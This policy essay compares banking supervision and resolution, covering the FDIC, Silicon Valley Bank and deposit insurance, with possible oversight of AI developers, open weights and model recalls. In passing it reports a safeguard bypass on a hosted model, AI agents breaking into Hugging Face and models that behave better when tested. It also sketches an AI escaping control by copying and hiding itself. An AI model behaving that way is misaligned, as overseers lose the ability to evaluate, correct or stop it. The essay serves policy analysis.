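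Axios reported in September 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. The American announcement also included a channel for discussing AI incidents, which could help in an emergency if each side trusts the other's account. But the agreement gives neither country a right to examine the other's companies, or even a promise that someone is examining them. It is closer to the first meetings of bank supervisors after Herstatt than to the rules that followed BCCI.

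Italy's experience with DeepSeek shows what a host country can do without cooperation. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked the Chinese developer what it did with users' personal information. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights and run it, which no order to DeepSeek could prevent.

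A government could require a foreign developer to set up a local company, as the Fed does with large foreign banks. For AI, the company's capital would be less useful than things officials could reach quickly, so it might have to run the model on servers in the country, keep the logs there, employ managers with the authority to switch the service off, and hold enough money to pay fines. The United States has done something similar with TikTok. Congress passed a law in 2024 that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell or face a ban, and the resulting joint venture took over the American business 21 months later, in January 2026. At the pace of early 2026, the leading AI model would change about 13 times in 21 months.

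A local company would help officials deal with misuse in their own country, but it would not show them how the developer trains its models. An examiner in Virginia could see that Moonshot's American servers were well run and still know nothing about an experiment in Beijing. Luxembourg had the same problem with BCCI's offices abroad. The host country can refuse entry until the home country offers a credible view of the rest of the company, but this works only if the company wants to enter.

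Open weights remove most of that leverage. A developer that gives its model away doesn't need a local office, a payment system or a sales contract, and nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reported the company's claim that its newest model scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 (45) and Kimi K3 (44). The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 that month.

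Running a large open-weight model still takes a lot of equipment. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, has about a trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. Most users would rent the necessary machines from a cloud company. Microsoft and Amazon, which are both subject to American law, offered DeepSeek's R1 model within days of its release in January 2025. A supervisor could require such companies to test a powerful open-weight model before offering it and to watch for criminal use.

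Supervising cloud companies would cover many ordinary customers but not a determined attacker. A criminal group could rent computers in another country or buy its own, and smaller models run on much cheaper machines. Supervision is worthwhile for reducing casual misuse, but it can't replace an examination of the developer before release, which only the home country can compel.

### Whether American supervision would cover enough

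Supporters of supervision can reasonably reply that the United States could do most of the supervising alone, because most of the companies at the frontier are American. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that every model to lead its Capabilities Index since 2023 had come from an American developer. Chinese models had been seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

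Because of this lead, American examiners would usually see a new danger first. OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking ability on 7 August 2026. If Chinese developers were seven months behind on this skill, one of them would reach it around March 2027. The historical range of the gap would put the date between December 2026 and October 2027. In the meantime, officials could warn hospitals and software companies and help them fix the weaknesses that the American model had found. These dates are rough, because Epoch AI measures the general ability of publicly released models. A country could be closer in hacking than in mathematics, or keep its best models secret.

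Supervision could also help protect the American lead. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which they could use to train their own. Examiners could press American companies to detect such copying sooner and guard their weights against theft. A company suffers only part of the harm when a rival government obtains its model, so it may spend less on security than the public would want.

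Critics are right that delay can erode the American lead over Chinese developers. A wait of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei has proposed, would use up about half to three quarters of the smallest gap that Epoch AI found. Whether the lost time accumulates depends on the rule. If every release waited 90 days while the company's research continued, American models would reach the public 90 days later than before, but the delay would not grow with each new model. If examiners stopped the research itself for 90 days each year, the lost time would add up, and an average lead of seven months could disappear in under three years unless Chinese developers slowed down too. This is a strong reason for a supervisor to prefer targeted orders and short pauses in research.

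The more serious weakness in the reply is that a model able to help an amateur make a weapon is just as dangerous whether it ranks first or tenth. American supervision can slow the arrival of such a model and give people time to prepare, but a Chinese developer could later release a similar one with open weights and no examination. The delay helps only if officials use it, for example to get software companies to fix the flaws that an American model has found.

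The reply also depends on the American lead over Chinese developers, which could disappear. If Chinese developers caught up, American examiners would no longer see new dangers months ahead, and strict orders to American companies would be more likely to move the frontier abroad. The US government would then need information from inside Chinese companies that only the Chinese government could provide. Bank supervisors agreed on minimum standards for sharing that kind of information only in 1992, after 18 years and several bank failures, so there is a case for starting similar talks on AI while the United States still has a lead.

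## Failed banks can be closed safely, but some AI failures cannot be undone

Bank supervisors sometimes miss a danger until it is too late to save the bank. The public can tolerate this because the authorities can close a failed bank while its customers keep access to most or all of their money. Parts of that procedure would also work for a bankrupt AI developer. But governments worry most about harm caused by a developer's systems, and closing the company might not stop it.

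### How the authorities close a bank

An ordinary American company that can't pay its debts usually goes to a bankruptcy court. A failed bank goes to the FDIC, which becomes its receiver, taking over the bank's property and all the powers of its managers and shareholders. Courts can review the FDIC's decisions only in limited circumstances, so it can act within days. The FDIC's *Resolutions Handbook* (2025) sets out the usual steps:

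1. The authority that granted the bank's charter warns the FDIC that the bank may fail. FDIC staff visit the bank and list what it owns and owes.
2. The FDIC confidentially invites healthy banks to bid. It first asks each bidder's own regulator for approval, and bidders then study the failing bank's records online.
3. Bidders send sealed offers. The FDIC compares them with each other and with the cost of selling the assets piecemeal. The law normally requires it to choose whatever costs the insurance fund least.
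4. The chartering authority closes the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver. Deposits and many of the assets pass to the winning bidder, and customers become customers of the new bank.
5. The FDIC sells whatever the buyer didn't take and pays the creditors in a fixed order. Creditors have at least 90 days after the closure to file their claims, and the FDIC then has 180 days to decide on each one.

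When a bank is slowly running out of capital, preparing to close it generally takes 90 days or less, and the FDIC calls off the sale if the bank finds new investors in the meantime. A run on deposits leaves much less time. If the FDIC has no buyer, it can pay insured depositors directly or create a bridge bank, a temporary bank that keeps the business open until a buyer appears.

The order of payment decides who bears the losses. Suppose a failed bank owes $60bn to insured depositors, $30bn to uninsured depositors and $5bn to other creditors, and the FDIC raises $81bn from its assets after expenses. The insurance fund has already made sure that insured depositors lose nothing, so the FDIC takes their place in the queue. It shares the $81bn with the uninsured depositors in proportion to their claims, and each gets 90 cents on the dollar. The fund loses $6bn, the uninsured depositors lose $3bn,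 the other creditors lose all $5bn, and the shareholders get nothing. (The example leaves out lenders who hold collateral, since they can usually recover its value first.)

Banks pay regular premiums into the FDIC's deposit insurance fund. At the end of 2025, the fund held $153.9bn and the FDIC had 60 banks on its problem list, according to American Banker's *Banks close 2025 with strong profits, higher lending*. If the fund ran out, the FDIC could borrow from the Treasury.

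### Silicon Valley Bank after its closure

California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, in the middle of a run by its uninsured depositors. The FDIC had no buyer ready. It first set up a temporary institution and expected to pay out the insured deposits and liquidate the rest of the bank, according to *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures* (Carpenter and Contino, 2023), a legal analysis for Congress. Most of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, so their owners would have had to wait to learn how much they would get back.

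Officials changed course within two days. On Sunday 12 March, according to the FDIC, the Treasury Secretary invoked the systemic risk exception, which lets the FDIC spend more than the cheapest option requires if that option would seriously harm the economy. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each recommend this by a two-thirds majority, and the Treasury Secretary must consult the president. The FDIC used the exception to guarantee every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had just closed. Both reopened on Monday as bridge banks, and customers could access all their money.

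Two weeks later, on 26 March, First Citizens Bank of North Carolina agreed to take over all the deposits and about $72bn of assets. The FDIC gave it a discount of $16.5bn and kept about $90bn of assets to sell later, as Fortune (2023) reported. The FDIC also agreed to share any losses on the failed bank's commercial loans. At the time, it expected the failure to cost its deposit insurance fund about $20bn.

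The FDIC's loss estimate changed as it sold assets. In March 2024 it put the combined loss from Silicon Valley Bank and Signature at $22.5bn, of which $19.2bn came from protecting uninsured depositors. It reduced its estimates in 2024 and again in 2025, and by July 2026 the expected cost of protecting uninsured depositors was $16.7bn, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The FDIC recovered this from 110 banks that each had more than $5bn of uninsured deposits, an average of about $150 million per bank. The guarantee did not cover the failed banks' shareholders and bondholders.

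The Congressional Research Service also describes criticisms of the guarantee. Officials with broad emergency powers may have "itchy trigger fingers", other banks might have withstood the withdrawals without the guarantee, and large depositors may take less care in future if they expect a rescue. Congress has since required the failed bank's regulator to report on its own supervision whenever officials use the exception. These criticisms are serious, but they concern whether the authorities provided too much protection. Three years later, the authorities could still state the cost and name the banks that had paid it.

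### Why supervisors accept some failures

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority says in its approach to banking supervision that it does not seek to run a "zero-failure regime". It tries instead to ensure that a failing bank doesn't seriously disrupt the services people rely on. An aviation regulator could hardly take the same position on air crashes.

A working resolution procedure makes it reasonable to let banks fail. Credit Connect's *Bank of England streamlines reporting and disclosure requirements* (2026) describes the aim of the UK procedure as allowing banks to fail without interrupting payments or access to deposits, and without using public money. Banks have to plan for their own failure. The Bank of England sold Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1 on the Monday after the parent closed, and the subsidiary's customers could keep using their accounts.

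People also accept a few bank failures in exchange for loans. Tarullo points out that a bank with no risk at all could hold only government debt. It could still offer current accounts, but it could not lend to a family buying a house or to a new business. Congress has never said how safe banks should be, and Tarullo thinks the answer must be less than perfectly safe.

Insurance spreads the cost of those failures. Suppose a country has 100 banks, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year, and each failure costs the insurance fund $2bn:

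Expected yearly cost = 100 × 0.01 × $2bn = $2bn

A premium of $20 million a year from each bank would cover this in the long run. The cost would vary from year to year, with no failures in about 37% of years and two or more in about 26%. A fund that started each year with $6 billion could pay for three failures, and the chance of more than three in any year would be only 2%.

These percentages assume that banks fail independently, which they often don't. If all 100 banks failed together once a century and never otherwise, the average cost would still be $2bn a year, but the bill in the bad year would be $200bn. A government can cope with this by borrowing the money and recovering it slowly. Many lenders did fail together in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s. Carpenter and Contino cite a study that counted 1,043 failures, which cost taxpayers $124bn and the industry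 $29bn.

The financial crisis of 2008 did damage that no insurance fund could repair. The United States lost more than eight million jobs, and employment did not regain its earlier peak until 2014. Some people who lost homes or careers never got them back. The authorities avoided using resolution on the largest banks. Instead, they arranged mergers for some and put public money into others, and at Citigroup they agreed to share losses on $306bn of assets. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank outside the FDIC's reach, went through ordinary bankruptcy, and panic spread through the markets.

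Congress responded in 2010 by requiring the largest banking groups to write plans for their own failure, known as living wills. It also let the FDIC close a financial company like Lehman if bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. The authorities have never used that power, so nobody knows whether they could close one of the biggest groups without a crisis. They have shown they can close a bank the size of Silicon Valley Bank, which was about the sixteenth largest in the country.

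The bank failures of 2008 did lasting damage that was not only financial. But governments could count most of the losses and borrow to limit them, and the economy eventually grew past its old size. In the worst AI scenarios, there might be no recovery.

### When a developer runs out of money

An insolvent AI developer would go through ordinary bankruptcy. It has no depositors, and most of its customers could switch to a rival within weeks. Investors and lenders would lose money. If banks had lent heavily to build its data centres, its failure could become a problem for bank supervisors, who have the tools to deal with it.

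A developer's insolvency also creates dangers that a bank's does not. A company running out of money may cut back on security and model monitoring. Engineers may leave before anyone has decided who will guard the models' weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run them. A bankruptcy trustee has to raise money for creditors, and the weights could be the company's most valuable asset, so the trustee might sell them to the highest bidder even if that bidder is careless with them.

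Bank resolution suggests remedies for most of this. The FDIC also tries to raise as much as it can, but it deals only with buyers whose regulators have approved them. A law could likewise require anyone who buys a dangerous model's weights to accept supervision. Each developer could write a living will explaining who would keep monitoring running, where the weights would be stored, and how a hospital that relied on the model would switch to another one.

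The developer would also need to set aside money to carry out the plan. If guarding and monitoring its models cost $5 million a week, a 13-week wind-down would need $65 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on research. American nuclear plant operators already have to set aside money to dismantle their reactors. An AI supervisor could adopt this part of the bank model with few changes.

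### What a developer can take back

Selling a company's assets does nothing about harm its models have already caused. How much of that harm anyone can undo depends partly on who controls the running copies.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a hosted model, so customers used it over the internet while the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around its safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone.

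Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent that time working with Anthropic on the model. A single decision had affected every user at once, and the repair covered every copy. The episode resembles a bank closing on Friday and reopening under new arrangements, except that the interruption was much longer.

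The case is stronger evidence that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn than that this one should have been. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including one from a Chinese company, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the suspension removed very little danger. It also caused problems for users. *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* (Pygas, 2026) quotes Anthropic's objection to the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people used, and the new classifier blocks a larger number of harmless requests from programmers.

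Withdrawing a model stops new harm but does not reverse what users have already done with it. If someone had used Fable 5 to write a working attack between 9 and 12 June, the attack would still have worked after Anthropic switched the model off. Software companies can usually fix the flaw, as they do after any other attack.

The AI incidents that became public in 2026 were mostly recoverable. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company could pause the models involved because it was running them itself. This supports the case for correcting problems after they appear, but it is weak evidence about models that a developer no longer controls, because OpenAI and Anthropic could still stop the models involved in their incidents.

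### What nobody can take back

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't shut the model down. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them on an online forum. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people kept downloading them. A developer that publishes its weights on purpose, as several Chinese companies do, gives up the same control. It can release a safer version later, but it can't make anyone use it, and users can often remove the safeguards with a little extra training. If Fable 5's weights had been public in June, Anthropic could have added the new classifier only to its own copies.

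A theft would have the same result, although the thief might keep the weights secret, and the developer might not know it had lost control of them. A bank whose money is stolen can see the loss in its accounts, and its insurer can replace the money.

Stolen or published weights may do little harm if the model can't do anything very dangerous, so an irreversible failure isn't always a severe one. A pathogen made with a model's help could cause a failure that is both. Health officials stopped the 2003 SARS outbreak in about eight months, mainly by isolating patients, after it had killed nearly 800 people. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared twenty years earlier started to spread again, and many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Its descendants circulated until 2009. Someone who designed a pathogen to spread would presumably try to make it behave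 more like the influenza than like SARS.

This is one reason Anthropic considers severe biological risks harder to manage than hacking. Its June policy essay says that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology and that a catastrophe could be much larger. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but it takes months at best to develop a vaccine, make enough of it and persuade people to take it.

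The other case that might be beyond repair is an AI system that escapes human control altogether. If it made a few copies of itself on rented computers, the owners of those computers could delete them. If it could hide, earn money and break into new machines faster than people could find it, they might never get rid of it. No system is known to have done this, and METR's tests suggested in June that limited ability was still the main thing preventing it. Researchers disagree about whether it will ever be a realistic danger, but few would claim there is a procedure for reversing it.

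### Why no premium covers the worst cases

An insurer could try to treat AI accidents like bank failures by multiplying each possible loss by its yearly probability and adding up the results. The table does this for one imaginary developer, first assuming that an accident ten times larger is ten times rarer, then assuming that it is only five times rarer.

| Size of accident | Yearly chance (ten times rarer) | Expected yearly cost | Yearly chance (five times rarer) | Expected yearly cost |
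|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 10% | $100m | 10% | $100m |
| $10bn | 1% | $100m | 2% | $200m |
| $100bn | 0.1% | $100m | 0.4% | $400m |
| $1tn | 0.01% | $100m | 0.08% | $800m |
| $10tn | 0.001% | $100m | 0.016% | $1.6bn |
| $100tn | 0.0001% | $100m | 0.0032% | $3.2bn |
| Total | | $600m | | $6.3bn |

Under the first assumption, every row adds $100 million, so the total depends on where the insurer stops, and the method doesn't provide a stopping point. Under the second, the last row adds more than all the others combined. That row describes an accident costing about a year of world output, with a chance of about 1 in 31,000 a year. No one has the data to distinguish that chance from one ten times higher or lower, and the premium would rise or fall by billions of dollars depending on the guess.

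An insurer can make the sum manageable by capping what it pays. With a limit of $10bn per accident, the premium under the first assumption falls to about $211 million, and adding more rows hardly changes it. Congress used this kind of limit in 1957 to make nuclear power insurable. But the public then bears any losses above $10bn, and those are the losses that worry people about AI.

A premium also works only if somebody can pay the claim and money is a useful remedy. The American deposit insurance fund could pay for the $100bn accident in the table but not for the $1tn one. The Treasury could borrow more, up to a point. After an epidemic that killed millions, compensation would help the survivors, but it would not restore what they had lost, as a refund does for a depositor. For losses on that scale, a supervisor has to concentrate on making the accident less likely, because sharing the bill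 afterwards helps little.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the standard economic argument for extra caution before an irreversible choice. They considered whether to develop wild land when no one knows how much future generations will value it undeveloped. An owner who waits can still build if she learns that the land isn't worth preserving, but once she builds, she can't restore it if she learns that it was. Waiting therefore has a value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, that she misses if she compares only the average benefits of the two choices. The argument applies even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

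Whether a model is hosted matters for the same reason. Suppose a developer can release a model now or test it for six months first. Releasing it now would bring $1bn of benefits over those six months. After that, there is a 90% chance the model is harmless and brings another $10bn, and a 10% chance it helps criminals and causes $40bn of harm. The tests would reveal which is true.

If the developer publishes the weights now, it can't take them back, so the expected benefit is

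$1bn + (0.9 × $10bn) − (0.1 × $40bn) = $6bn

If it tests the model first, it publishes the weights only if they are harmless:

0.9 × $10bn = $9bn

Waiting is worth $3bn more, even though publishing at once looked like a good bet. Now suppose the developer hosts the model instead, and can withdraw it after six months if the tests go badly. If criminals do little damage in that time, the expected benefit of releasing it now is

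$1bn + (0.9 × $10bn) = $10bn

In that case it is better to release the model at once, even with the same odds and the same possible harm.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something. If the tests reveal nothing, it will face the same gamble in six months, worth $5bn by then, and it will have given up $1bn. Tests can miss dangerous models because some models can recognise a test and behave better during it, but imperfect tests can still be useful. If they catch half of the dangerous models and never raise a false alarm, waiting is worth $7bn, which is still better than publishing now.

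Delay can also do more harm than the information is worth. In the example, publishing at once is better if six months of benefits are worth more than $4bn. In its June essay, Anthropic expects AI to bring new drugs for diseases that nobody can treat today, and the death of a patient waiting for one is also irreversible. A long delay could also let a less careful competitor take the lead. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore doesn't support holding back every powerful model, but it does mean officials should compare what they would learn by waiting with what people would lose.

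Sceptics also object that the largest harms are disputed. Wills, who supports supervision, accepts that the most serious ones are speculative. If officials could cite an unlimited harm of unknown probability, they could forbid anything, because even a tiny chance of an enormous loss would outweigh an ordinary benefit. They would also have to forbid the safety research that uses the same models.

The law could prevent this by limiting which risks officials may consider. Anthropic proposes letting the government block or reverse a release only over hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up any of these. It also wants protection against political favouritism. The law could require officials to describe how the harm would occur and what test result would change their minds, and each block could expire unless they renewed it with new evidence. People would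 still reasonably disagree about how likely the harm was, but developers would know what evidence they had to provide.

### Approving first or correcting later

Dean Ball, who helped write AI policy in the Trump White House and wrote the Carnegie paper with Ramakrishnan, argued for a version of the bank model on the podcast *Central Air* in 2026. He wants the government to regulate how AI companies set their own rules, much as banks write their own lending policies within limits that regulators set. Josh Barro, one of the hosts, saw the appeal but pointed out that banks sometimes fail and that the present system took hundreds of years of trial and error to develop. Applying it to an industry whose leaders say their products might kill everyone "feels more than a little unsettling", he wrote, though he added that Ball doesn't think there is a real alternative.

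Barro's worry is well founded where a failure can't be undone. Bank regulators learned from the failures of Herstatt, BCCI and Silicon Valley Bank because the financial system survived each one. Nobody could learn that way from a large enough AI catastrophe. But most of what an AI developer does doesn't carry that risk, and treating every new model as a possible catastrophe would waste scarce examiners' time on harmless products.

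Tarullo notes that banks need advance approval for things like mergers and new branches. For most other matters, examiners review what a bank has done and tell it what to correct. An AI supervisor could likewise require advance approval where a mistake would be hard to reverse, and review other decisions afterward.

| Decision | If it goes wrong | When the supervisor should act |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a hosted model with no serious new dangers | The developer can change or withdraw it | Afterwards, using logs and incident reports |
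| Testing a model that can use tools | Staff can stop it if they notice in time | Approve the test environment beforehand, then inspect it regularly |
| Training a model likely to have dangerous skills | Thieves may copy it, and nobody can recall the copies | Check security before training starts |
| Releasing a hosted model that could help make a biological weapon | One successful user may be enough | Before release |
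| Publishing the weights of a very capable model | Nobody can recall them | Before publication |
| Letting AI systems build their successors with little human review | People may be unable to correct the result | Before it begins |

The two approaches differ mainly in who has to make the case. If a mistake would be easy to reverse, the developer should be free to go ahead unless officials can give a reason to stop it, but if no one could reverse the mistake, the developer should have to show that the step is safe enough. Uncertainty then counts against the developer. This is a heavy burden when tests are as imprecise as they were in 2026, so officials should apply this rule to as few decisions as possible.

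The experience of companies that have written their own safety rules also suggests keeping the list of decisions that need approval short. According to Anthropic's June essay, a fixed list can easily lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on requirements that turn out to matter little, while some of the largest risks aren't on the list. A supervisor could revise its list every few months and, once several developers had made a decision without trouble, stop requiring approval for it and rely on later correction instead.

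Advance approval also depends on examiners' judgment, whatever is on the list. Examiners missed the danger at Silicon Valley Bank, and AI examiners will sometimes approve a dangerous model. Deposit insurance still protected savers in 2023 because it did not depend on the examiners being right. The nearest equivalents for AI would be defences outside the developers, such as screening DNA orders, storing protective equipment, preparing to make vaccines quickly and repairing old software in hospitals and power grids. These would also help against ordinary epidemics and hackers, so governments could pay for them now without first agreeing on how likely an AI catastrophe is.
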